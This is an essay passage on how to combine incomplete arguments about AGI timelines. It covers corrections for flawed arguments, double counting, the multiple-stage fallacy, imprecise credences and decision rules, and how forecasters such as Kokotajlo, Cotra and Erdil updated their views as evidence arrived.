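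## How should incomplete arguments be combined?

Base rates, trends, models and expert panels suggest dates for AGI that are decades apart, and each has a gap that nobody knows how to fill. Keeping several arguments and working out how much weight each deserves is better than picking a favorite and taking its date, as many people do.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Toby Ord and two colleagues set out the basic rule while studying catastrophes that experts considered extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

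P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies a 60% chance of AGI within five years. You think the argument is 40% likely to be sound, and your estimate would be 10% if it isn't. Your probability should then be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, which is 30%. Someone impressed by the argument might simply adopt the 60%, while someone who finds a flaw in it might drop to almost nothing, even though AGI could still arrive within five years if the argument is bad.

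The 10% has to come from a source other than the argument, such as base rates. It should be what you would believe if you knew the argument was unsound, which may differ from what you believed before you heard it.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the real probability is about one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point about a computer model that gives a candidate a 99.9999999% chance of winning an election. Nobody should be that sure of the result, because the chance that the model is wrong is much higher than one in a billion.

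This applies to arguments for long timelines too. Benson-Tilsen gives about a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. If he were 80% sure of the reasoning behind that estimate and would say 10% without it, his overall estimate should be 2.8%, and 2 percentage points of that would come from the 20% chance that his reasoning is wrong.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed can halve a forecast about AGI, because arguments about AGI are far less reliable than scientific papers. Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, but they are thinking of papers with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw.

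*Probing the Improbable* suggests estimating an argument's reliability by looking separately at its theory, its model and its calculations. The original *AI 2027* forecast had possible or actual problems with all three. Its theory was that longer time horizons lead to AI that can take over coding. Its model left out how much harder research gets as people use up the easy ideas. Its calculations included the bug that moved the median by nine months. Suppose someone gives the theory a 70% chance of being good enough, the model 65% if the theory is, and the calculations 90% if both are. The whole argument then has about a 41% chance of being good enough. "Good enough" depends on the question, since a nine-month error matters a great deal for a question about 2027 but very little for one about 2040.

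### One chain or several perspectives

Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written when he worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways of making a decision. In *sequence thinking*, a person builds one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, a person considers what several perspectives imply about the decision and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count.

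Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the space charity's value by multiplying its small chance of success by the enormous number of future lives. Karnofsky imagines this person cutting the estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other reasons. These cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still comes out ahead because the original number was so large. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, and notes that expert opinion and the record of similar charities favour vaccination.

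Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, mainly because a single missing or badly estimated step can invalidate a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson once justified having his body frozen after death with ten propositions, each of which he considered 50% to 80% likely. If one of them had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, the calculation would be useless. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person should distrust the whole argument, however good each step seems, and most people have some reason for similar caution about strange conclusions.

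This caution can go too far. Karnofsky calls demanding better support for stranger conclusions "regression to normality", and he believes most people do far too much of it. Sequence thinking makes assumptions visible and sometimes leads to important ideas that conventional wisdom would have ruled out. He therefore uses it to investigate a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. For timelines, that means studying the steps of a model like the AI Futures Project's and checking whether a different kind of evidence supports the same conclusion.

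Karnofsky acknowledges that cluster thinking doesn't include a method for producing a probability. The obvious method, averaging the probabilities from each perspective, makes sense only when the perspectives are rival views of the same evidence. Kokotajlo's curve in Ord's essay gave a 76% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2037. Davidson's base rates give roughly 5% for a similar period. Averaging the two would be a mistake, because the base rates leave out what AI can already do. A base rate is better used as a starting point and adjusted with further evidence. Averaging is more suitable for the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Erdil, who have seen much the same evidence and disagree about what it means.

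### Many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, used to look for one fairly strong argument on each important question. When he tried this on the question of whether to fund work on AI risk, his opinion kept changing as he learned more. In *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong*, he says that people whose views held up better seemed to rely on many weak arguments instead.

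Sinick illustrates this with the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises your earnings. He gives six arguments for it, including graduates' salaries, the signal it sends to employers and conventional wisdom, and he finds a reasonable counterargument to each. If each counterargument has an even chance of succeeding, independently of the others, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all six succeed. Some of them overlap, so he settles on about 90% confidence in the claim.

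Yudkowsky was unconvinced. Sinick had used the same approach to become more sympathetic to the physicist Roger Penrose's unorthodox claims about the mind, and Yudkowsky said that Penrose was simply wrong. Sinick replied that he was only hedging, as people do when they wear a seat belt without expecting a crash. Yudkowsky also said that anyone could come up with hordes of weak arguments against Penrose. This second objection is more serious for timelines, because weak arguments are easy to find. Someone who spends a month collecting reasons to expect AGI soon will end up with a long list, as will someone who looks for reasons to expect it late. The length of the list is evidence only if the person searched equally hard on both sides.

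### Counting the same evidence twice

Sinick thinks that when careful people go wrong with this method, they usually do so because all their weak arguments have the same hidden cause. He imagines an investor considering a start-up. Its sector is growing, colleagues recommend it, the project looks good and impressive people are joining, but a bubble may be the cause of all four.

Someone collecting signs that AGI is near could easily make the investor's mistake. They might notice that AI companies' revenue is rising fast, data-centre spending is breaking records, talented people are leaving other fields for AI, chief executives are giving early dates for AGI, and newspapers are writing about it far more often. An investment boom could produce all of these signs, whether or not AGI is close.

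Suppose you start with a 10% probability of AGI within five years, and each of the five signs is twice as likely to appear if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Each sign then has a *likelihood ratio* of two. If the signs are independent, your odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and your probability rises to 78%. If all five come from one cause, they count as only one sign, so your odds double once, to 2:9, and your probability rises to 18%.

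Most real cases lie somewhere in between. For each new sign, you can estimate how much more likely it is if AGI is near than if it isn't, *given the signs you have already counted*. If the first sign has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each of the others has a ratio of only 1.3 given the signs before it, the probability that AGI is near comes to 39%.

Sceptics can also double count. They may point out that AI does worse on messy tasks, designs poor evaluations, needs far more data than people do, rarely originates concepts and has replaced few employees. A sceptic who starts with a 50% chance of AGI within five years, and treats these as five independent signs that each halve the odds, ends up at 3%. If the signs all reflect one weakness, such as slow learning where no computer can score the answer, the sceptic should halve the odds only once, which leaves 33%. Researchers might also fix that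 weakness all at once.

The same caution applies to whole arguments. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument reduces the chance of being misled if it is independent of the first. Suppose you find another argument that implies 60% and is also 40% likely to be sound. If the two are independent, both fail 36% of the time. Using 60% when at least one is sound and 10% otherwise, you get 42%, instead of 30% with the first argument alone. But if they rest on the same premise and would fail together, the second adds nothing. Extrapolations of time horizons and of AI companies' revenue rest partly on the same premises.

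### Too many steps, or too few

Long chains can also go wrong in the opposite direction from Hanson's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, listed ten things that must happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at human cost or less, which they took to be under \$25 an hour:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
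| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than \$25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A depression does not derail it | 95% |

These multiply to 0.4%. Even with all five of the possible derailments removed, the result is only about 1%.

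Yudkowsky calls the typical error in such calculations the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his three complaints. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer to give moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. For even odds, each of the ten steps would need to be about 93% likely, and few people feel comfortable giving ten estimates that high.

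The first complaint is the hardest to guard against. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with even odds. If it is fast, each of ten steps has a 99% chance of succeeding, and if it is slow, each has a 61% chance. Every step then has an 80% chance on average. Multiplying those averages gives about 11%, but the chance that all ten succeed is actually about 46%. After seeing the first five steps succeed, you would be about 92% sure that progress was fast, so you would expect the rest to succeed too.

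Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger. They admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low, and say they tried to imagine each step's success before estimating the next. For example, in a world on track for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories far faster than today, but also expect a higher risk of war and heavy regulation.

A long comment in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* called the paper's argument "unnecessarily conjunctive". The commenter compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average. That chance is 50%, because one high number can make up for several low ones, but multiplying the five numbers' separate chances of being above average gives 3%. In the same way, the commenter argued, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The authors replied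 that their conditional probabilities allow for this. The commenter granted that the paper considers better-than-human efficiency when it estimates running costs, but couldn't see what its earlier estimates of 60% and 40% then represented.

The commenter has the stronger argument. In the same discussion, one of the authors agreed that the time AI needs to learn would be no obstacle if the algorithms already existed, but a serious one if they arrived in 2038. An early discovery would therefore make the second step much easier and leave more time to cut costs and build factories. If the first two steps went well, the remaining probabilities should rise a lot, and 16% for the third looks too low. But the milestone is demanding, since it includes cheap robots in large numbers, so a careful version of the same calculation could still give a low probability for 2043.

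Yudkowsky had used an earlier calculation by jefftk as a ridiculous example of the fallacy. jefftk answers that the method is still good. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and they do better than by guessing the total. Writing out the steps also counteracts people's tendency to assume that plans will go smoothly. jefftk's calculation was about whether to pay to be frozen after death. jefftk wanted the answer to be yes, and chose the threshold for signing up in advance, which is a good precaution against adjusting the steps until they give the preferred answer.

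Leaving out necessary steps makes a forecast too high. Someone may believe that AGI needs only continual learning and give researchers a 60% chance of solving that by 2030. If AGI also needs two things they haven't thought of, each with an independent 50% chance of being achieved by then, the chance of AGI by 2030 is only 15%. Most "we just need X" arguments are open to this objection. The error is harder to notice than the multiple-stage fallacy because the missing steps aren't there to criticise.

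People can also overestimate the chance of AGI by adding up many possible routes to it. A forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes how small overestimates add up. If someone lists eight separate ways AGI could arrive by 2030 and gives each a 7% chance, the total is 56%, but if each really has a 2% chance, the total should be 16%. Few people would notice the difference between 2% and 7% in any one case.

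A useful check is to estimate the probability of failure separately. A person who multiplies the probabilities of the required steps and gets 5% for success should be able to list ways of failing that add up to about 95%. If the failures they can find add up to only 60%, either they have missed some or their probabilities for the steps are too low.

### Does disagreement call for a wide distribution?

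In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is a wide distribution. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred. One reason he gives is that a narrow forecast requires believing that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, when they are half the time. The other is that many of the experts have wide distributions themselves, including those with early medians. In a set of leading forecasts from 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

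The first reason depends on the disputants being peers, and as with Demski and Benson-Tilsen, nobody can easily show that they are. Some of the disagreement also comes from people forecasting different milestones, which is no reason to widen a forecast for one particular milestone. (Ord partly avoids this problem by comparing Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil on a single question, when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs.)

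But most of Ord's conclusion follows from a weaker assumption. If you put all your probability before 2035 and another forecaster puts all of theirs after 2040, giving them even a 15% chance of being right moves your 90th percentile beyond 2040. To keep your 80% interval narrow, you would have to give everyone who expects a much later date a combined chance of less than 10%. That would take very strong reasons, given how little anyone has been able to test.

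The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Ord may be counting the same disagreement twice. Forecasters may have wide distributions partly because they have already allowed for each other's views.

A wide distribution still needs reasons for its shape. Ord's 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2126. Spreading that 80% evenly across the interval would move the median from 2038 to about 2077 and make the chance of arrival in the first five years much lower than Ord's one in five. Both distributions reflect the same humility about the range of possible dates, but they would lead to very different plans.

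Ord's forecast has an early peak and a long tail, like most other forecasters'. There are good reasons for this shape, such as the expected slowdown in the growth of computing power, but they are ordinary claims about AI that people can dispute. Disagreement among experts can show that a forecast should be wide, but to decide where to put its middle, we have to go back to the arguments about architectures, trends and base rates.

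### Who has to prove what?

People often try to avoid this work by saying that the other side has the burden of proof. A sceptic may say that AGI is an extraordinary idea, so anyone who expects it soon must prove it. Karnofsky took that demand seriously in 2021 and looked for evidence about how high the burden should be. One report he drew on extrapolated past economic growth and got explosive growth (more than 30% a year) at some time between 2043 and 2065. Another found no good economic reason to rule out transformative AI this century. A third examined the claim that AI researchers have always promised too much. It found that hype seemed to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how bad it was.

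At most, these reports show that someone shouldn't start with an extremely low probability of AGI arriving soon just because the idea sounds wild. The growth projection is also weak evidence for early dates, because a curve fitted to economic history contains no information about what AI still lacks.

Debates about AI timelines have no default verdict, unlike a criminal trial, where the burden of proof means the jury must acquit if the prosecution fails. Someone who says that AGI won't arrive within five years unless somebody proves otherwise is giving it a very low probability, which also needs support. If neither side can prove its case, it is reasonable to start from the base rate, adjust for whatever weak evidence there is, and settle on a probability somewhere in the middle.

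The blogger Scott Alexander describes a related mistake, the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. It is the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander was criticising Tyler Cowen's argument about the dangers of AI, but he says people had reasoned the same way about timelines for years, saying that nobody could know when AGI would arrive and then behaving as if it were decades away. He points out that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

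It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and plan as if AGI by 2028 were certain because nobody can rule it out. An event that nobody can rule out may still have a probability of only 2%.

High stakes can change what people should do without changing how likely AGI is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a possible disaster is big enough, people should take it seriously on weaker evidence. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned NASA before the launch. People who manage risks commonly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, and they can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. An obvious objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim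 for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on those probabilities, so someone still has to estimate them.

### Is one distribution warranted at all?

The 30% chance of AGI within five years in the worked example came from three guesses, so it is much less certain than the 30% chance of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 70 white ones. If the argument implies a probability between 40% and 80%, its chance of being sound is between 20% and 60%, and the fallback is between 5% and 20%, then the answer could be anything from 12% to 56%.

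Some philosophers think a person in this position should have an *imprecise credence*, a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, such as everything from 10% to 50%, instead of a single probability. This has some appeal when evidence is scarce, because a single probability may then depend on how the person divides up the possibilities and not on anything they know about AI. Someone with no idea whether AGI will arrive within five years might say 50%, because there are two possibilities. If they divided the next century into 20 five-year periods and considered each equally likely, they would say 5%.

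In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue against imprecise credences. In a version about AGI, you know that someone will offer you two bets, one straight after the other. The first pays you \$30 if AGI arrives within five years and costs you \$10 if it doesn't. The second costs you \$25 if AGI arrives within that time and pays you \$15 if it doesn't. Taking both makes you \$5 richer whatever happens.

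The first bet is worth taking if the chance of AGI is above 25%, and the second if it is below 37.5%. Someone whose credence runs from 10% to 50% therefore has no clear reason to take either. If they are allowed to refuse each bet, they can refuse both and give up the guaranteed \$5 from taking both, which seems irrational. Someone with a single probability, whatever it is, would take at least one of the bets.

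Defenders can reply that you should judge the two bets as a package. Since you know both are coming, you can see that refusing both is a bad plan and rule it out without settling on a probability. Elga's argument also counts against this reply. Once you have refused the first bet, the second offers exactly what it would have offered anyway, so it is unclear why your earlier refusal should oblige you to accept it. Defenders can answer that people often have good reason to stick to a plan they made when they could see all the choices ahead. Another reply is to adopt a rule that picks one number from the range, such as the middle, whenever you have to bet. This avoids the loss, but you then act just like someone who thought the probability was 30% all along.

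Imprecise credences have other problems. The range has exact endpoints, and 10% and 50% are no easier to justify than 30%. Evidence can also widen the range. For example, one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 turns 10–50% into 18–67%. And a range that includes 0% will still include it after any amount of evidence.

Elga's objection is a good reason to have a definite way of making choices, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AGI supports one particular number. Presenting 30% as the only figure the evidence supports would be misleading. Someone can give 30% as the figure they act on and 10–50% as the range they find defensible.

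### Choosing with a range

The difference matters when a decision turns on it. Suppose a plan costs 1 and returns 4 if AGI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is 4p − 1, where p is the chance of AGI. At 10% it loses 0.6, at 50% it gains 1, and it breaks even at 25%. Someone whose range is 10–50% can't tell from the range alone whether to go ahead, so they need a further rule. Philosophers and economists have proposed several:

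| Rule | What you do | This plan |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | Choose one figure, here 30%, and maximise the expected gain | Accept, for a gain of 0.2 |
| Unanimity | Change course only if the change is better at every probability in the range | Reject |
| Maximin | Choose the option whose worst expected result is best | Reject, because −0.6 is worse than 0 |
| Weighted ends | Average the worst and best expected results, with weights that reflect your caution | Accept if the best result gets more than 37.5% of the weight |
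| Minimax regret | Choose the option that could turn out least far behind the better one | Accept, because the regret is at most 0.6 with the plan and 1 without it |

Requiring every argument to agree before acting protects people from acting on weak evidence, but it favours whatever they are already doing. If a plan were already running, the same rule would keep it going unless every argument favoured stopping.

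Maximin's recommendation can depend on whether a plan brings a gain or prevents a loss. Suppose the plan prevents a loss of 4 instead of bringing a gain of 4. With the plan, you lose 1 for certain. Without it, your expected loss is 0.4 if the chance of AGI is 10% and 2 if it is 50%. Maximin now recommends the plan, because a loss of 1 is better than a worst case of 2, although the expected difference the plan makes is the same as before at every probability. Most preparations for AGI are meant to prevent losses, so a cautious person using this rule would often prepare even when the chance seemed fairly low.

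Minimax regret gives the same answer in both versions, but adding a third option can change which of the first two it favours, even if nobody would choose the third. The weighted rule requires another number that nobody can measure. Using a single probability avoids all of these problems, and it is the best default for someone who has to make many decisions that should be consistent with each other. But a single probability doesn't show how easily the answer could have been different.

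The range can show which decisions depend on the exact probability. A plan that costs 1 and returns 20 breaks even at 5%, so it is worthwhile everywhere between 10% and 50%. A plan that returns only 1.5 for the same cost breaks even at 67%, so it isn't worthwhile anywhere in that range. We can decide on both plans without settling the dispute over timelines.

With the plan that returns 4, however, it may be worth investigating first. In the example that gave 30%, the chance of AGI was 60% if the argument was sound and 10% if it wasn't. If you could find out which before paying for the plan, you would go ahead only when the argument was sound. You would do so 40% of the time, with an expected gain of 1.4 when you did, or 0.56 overall. Going ahead without checking has an expected gain of 0.2, so it would be worth spending up to 0.36, more than a third of the plan's cost, to learn whether the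 argument is sound.

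## What should change the view, and how should it be stated?

Nobody can simply pay to find out whether an argument about AGI is sound. The evidence will come in pieces, as companies release models and years go by without AGI. How far each piece should move a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

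How impressive a result looks therefore matters less than how differently the two sides expected it.

People who announce a change of mind seldom say by what ratio their odds changed, but readers can calculate it from the old and new probabilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3. A reader who thinks easily checked software tasks are weak evidence about research can accept that AIs now often do them and still think the odds should have risen by less. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* had moved the other way, concluding that most ways of automating this work before 2028 would now require a large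 breakthrough that departed from existing trends.

### When another year passes

The simplest piece of evidence is a year without AGI. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI. You expect a 25% chance of AGI each year if they are enough, and 2% a year if they aren't and researchers have to look for something better. Your estimate for the coming year is the average, 13.5%.

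Suppose four years pass without AGI. The chance of that was 0.75⁴, or 32%, if current methods are enough, and 0.98⁴, or 92%, if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.34, so the probability that current methods are enough falls from 50% to about 26%. The chance of AGI in the following year is then 0.26 × 25% + 0.74 × 2%, or about 8%.

| Years without AGI | Chance that current methods are enough | Chance of AGI in the next year |
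|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 43% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 37% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 26% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 11% | 4.4% |

This view assigns a 62% chance to four years passing without AGI, so that outcome would not refute it. But those four years would cut the probability of the view's most optimistic part by about half, so someone who holds the view couldn't just move every date back by four years.

The same numbers show why it helps to write down the expected evidence beforehand. If AGI arrives within the four years, which has a 38% chance, the probability that current methods were enough rises to 90%. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances (0.38 × 90% + 0.62 × 26%) gives the original 50%, apart from rounding. Coherent beliefs always average out this way, so if a result would raise your probability, its absence must lower it, at least slightly. People who decide what a result means only after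 seeing it can easily break this rule by counting successes as evidence and explaining failures away.

Benson-Tilsen asked Demski whether AGI had roughly the same chance of arriving every year, or whether reaching 2030 without it would show that Demski had been wrong about something. Demski said his yearly chance would plummet after 2030, because money for ever larger training runs would run out and because the absence of anything "crazy" by then would be evidence against deep learning. The table covers only the second reason. If slower growth in computing power also cut the optimistic hypothesis from 25% a year to 10%, the yearly chance after four years without AGI would be 4% instead of 8%.

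What AI does in those four years matters too. A single observation that is three times as likely if current methods are enough as if they are not would bring the probability back to about 50%. To use such observations well, people have to say in advance which ones they expect and how much each would change the probability.

### What three forecasters said would move them

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil tried to do this in a three-hour written dialogue in 2023. At the start, Kokotajlo's median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in six dated stages and asked what probability each of them would give to "AGI by 2027" as each stage came true.

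| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% | |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 reads screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% | Yes, late |
| Mid-2024: the model becomes a popular general assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% | Partly, late |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% | Unclear |
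| Mid-2025: an assistant keeps learning from its users, millions treat it as a colleague, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% | Partly |
| Early 2026: the next version does basically all the AI research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% | No |
| Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |

The verdicts in the last column are rough. Models that could operate a computer from screenshots arrived in late 2024. Assistants that work unattended caught on with programmers well before most other people found them useful. For the fourth stage, METR's finding that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic fits the claim about productivity, but companies still mostly train a model and then freeze its weights. The fifth stage clearly hasn't happened. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own.

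The forecasters gave very different probabilities, but their odds would have risen by similar factors. By the fourth stage, Kokotajlo's odds would have risen ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's almost sevenfold. They largely agreed about how strong the evidence would be and disagreed about their starting probabilities, so none of the first four stages could have settled their dispute.

Their apparent disagreement about the fifth stage, which multiplies Erdil's odds by 44 and the others' by about two, was mostly a misunderstanding. Erdil took "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean that AI was running the whole company, which he thought would practically require AGI. Cotra took it to mean that AI did the research while humans managed it. Erdil said that on her reading he would be far below 95%, and might not change his estimate from the fourth stage at all.

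He had already complained that the stages were too vague for anyone to judge whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought the exercise was worth doing anyway. He later explained that the scenario had been a quick thought experiment, about a year faster than his median at the time. He and others have since repeated the exercise, and participants found it more useful to write out their own median scenario than to discuss one.

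Each probability assumes that its stage happens on time, so a stage that comes a year late is weaker evidence for AGI by 2027. The phrase "by 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean by the start of the year or by the end.

### How they changed their minds

Erdil also described his own median future, which has turned out to be too slow. He expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, but it took less than two. He expected individual AI companies to have revenue of around \$30 billion a year after ten years, but a commenter calculated in early 2025 that OpenAI would reach that level in 2026 if its revenue kept tripling.

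Erdil responded by shortening his median timeline for automating remote work from 40 years to 30. He said he hadn't cut it by a factor of two or three, as fast progress in mathematics and revenue might suggest, because AI's long-term coherence and agency had improved only about as fast as he expected. This was a reasonable way to update, since he had said in 2023 that losing coherence over long chains of thought might keep AI from doing engineers' jobs. But he has since moved his median earlier again, to 2045 and then 2040, so his updates may have been too small.

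Cotra had expected AI agents to take two to three years to master new tests made up of tasks that take experts up to a few hours. By early 2025, they looked likely to take half as long, and this was the main reason her timelines became substantially shorter. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and do her shopping by then, but none was good enough for her to use. She said her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if that assistant had arrived as well.

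Cotra thought the absence of AI assistants in 2024 was at least some evidence for longer timelines. How much depended on whether you had expected to see them by then if superintelligence was coming by 2027. Kokotajlo didn't count their absence against his own view, because his 2021 forecast had placed the age of AI assistants in 2026, only a year or two before superintelligence. Without that earlier forecast, his answer would have looked like an excuse made up after the fact.

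### When is a task "realistic"?

A commenter on the debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski gave one of the clearest statements of what evidence would change their mind. The commenter doubted confident short timelines mainly because LLMs were bad at agency, or getting things done over a long period. Claude made terrible decisions when it ran a vending-machine business, and no LLM had finished a Pokémon game without software that people adjusted as it played. If AI began to show competent agency, the commenter would give the short-timelines view a probability of at least 75%.

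Someone asked a commenter whether it would count if AI often completed messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week and require checking back with whoever set them. The commenter said yes, and added that time horizons above 8–16 hours on "realistic" software tasks would be enough. These two conditions differ, because a working week is 40 hours and the commenter didn't mention checking back in the second.

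METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached that range in February 2026. But in a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained and none involves a back-and-forth with a person. It concludes that there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback. On OpenAI's own research tasks, which are realistic, October's success rates imply a 50% horizon of only a little over two hours. The commenter also didn't specify a success rate, which matters because METR's horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

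The condition has therefore been met on one reasonable interpretation of its original wording and not on another. A sceptic may sincerely say that METR's tasks were never realistic, and a believer may just as sincerely reply that this objection came only after AI had passed the test.

Some sceptics have conceded that they were wrong. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post, argued that drawing straight lines on graphs didn't justify expecting AGI before 2030. A note added in 2026 reads "It looks like I was wrong!" but doesn't identify the mistaken claim or give a new probability.

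The commenter could have avoided most of this by naming a set of tasks, a success rate, a date and a person to judge the result. Even then, it would be unwise to rely on one number alone. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's picture of progress in 2025 depended largely on horizons between one and four hours, a range in which it had only 14 tasks.

### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics are often accused of calling an ability essential until AI acquires it, then choosing another. Demski warned Benson-Tilsen about this and compared it to the "god of the gaps", which credits God with whatever science hasn't explained yet. Creativity is especially easy to redefine because many new ideas look obvious once someone has had them. Demski knew of one sceptic, Cole, who had accepted an example of an LLM innovating but hadn't found it very exciting.

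Demski also granted that people sometimes need to move the goalposts. If a machine passes a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect, it would be foolish to keep using the test. Fluent conversation may be such a case. But someone who drops a test should admit that their expectations were wrong and state the next test before anyone knows the result, because otherwise no result can count against them.

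People with short timelines do the same thing. When an AI agent fails at a simple business, they can say it has the ability but its training hasn't made it try. The commenter who proposed the 8–16 hour crux thought this might be right but might also be "cope". The commenter also complained that many people expect AGI before 2030 yet dismiss every failure by saying researchers haven't had enough years to work on it. If a few years aren't enough to fix an agent that can't run a vending machine, they may not be enough to reach AGI either.

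Another participant in the discussion gave a better version of the "too early" defence, one that excuses the failures of 2025 but also sets a date after which the excuse will no longer work. This person argued that companies had only got training for agents to work in late 2024, so the models of 2026 would give a first reasonable idea of its limits and those of 2027 a much clearer one.

People also use "AGI" to mean different things. Demski wanted to use it for the fairly general AI of 2025 and to call the dangerous kind "superintelligence". Benson-Tilsen thought this was a terrible idea, because half of their argument was about whether current systems were generally intelligent. If each had kept his own definition, Demski could have said that AGI had arrived and Benson-Tilsen could have denied it, without either having to change his mind about anything.

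Benson-Tilsen objected more broadly that demanding measurable predictions is a bad response when people do it to avoid understanding an idea that is still hard to put into words. We constantly rely on judgements that we couldn't turn into bets, such as whether a friend is trustworthy. He also thinks benchmarks are bound to miss what he cares about, because a practical benchmark needs short, similar tasks with clear results, while general intelligence is most evident in long, unfamiliar work where success is hard to define.

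He has a good point about benchmarks, and METR's trouble in measuring collaboration supports it, but that doesn't exempt vague claims from testing. A prediction can rely on human judgement instead of a score, as Benson-Tilsen's prediction about mathematical concepts does. He could make it much easier to test by choosing a few mathematicians and a date, and agreeing to accept their verdict on whether LLMs have produced many concepts worth using. Without something like this, others can still learn from his reasons, but they have little way to tell whether he is turning out to be right.

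### Why one year is not enough

People who do give a testable forecast often reduce it to a year. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says most people treat that year as the point when they can start complaining that the forecast was wrong, though academics may hope they will read it as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and he worries that the public will dismiss a whole community when the year ends without the predicted events. Even if Kokotajlo's curve, which peaks in 2028, were exactly right, anyone who named that year would still have about a three in four chance of looking wrong.

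Giving a timeline as a single year can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord points out that both statements are true on his own probability distribution. The first speaker stresses an early possibility because it matters so much, while the second describes where more of the probability lies.

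A published forecast is better if it gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the milestone, the main premises, how much of it comes from deferring to others, and the results that would change it.

### What bets can and can't show

Many people think a serious forecaster should be willing to bet. A bet forces both sides to agree on exact wording, and anyone who exaggerates risks losing money. The commenter with the 8–16 hour crux offered the *AI 2027* team a cash bet on such horizons, which they didn't accept. Accepting would have required both sides to decide in advance what "realistic" meant.

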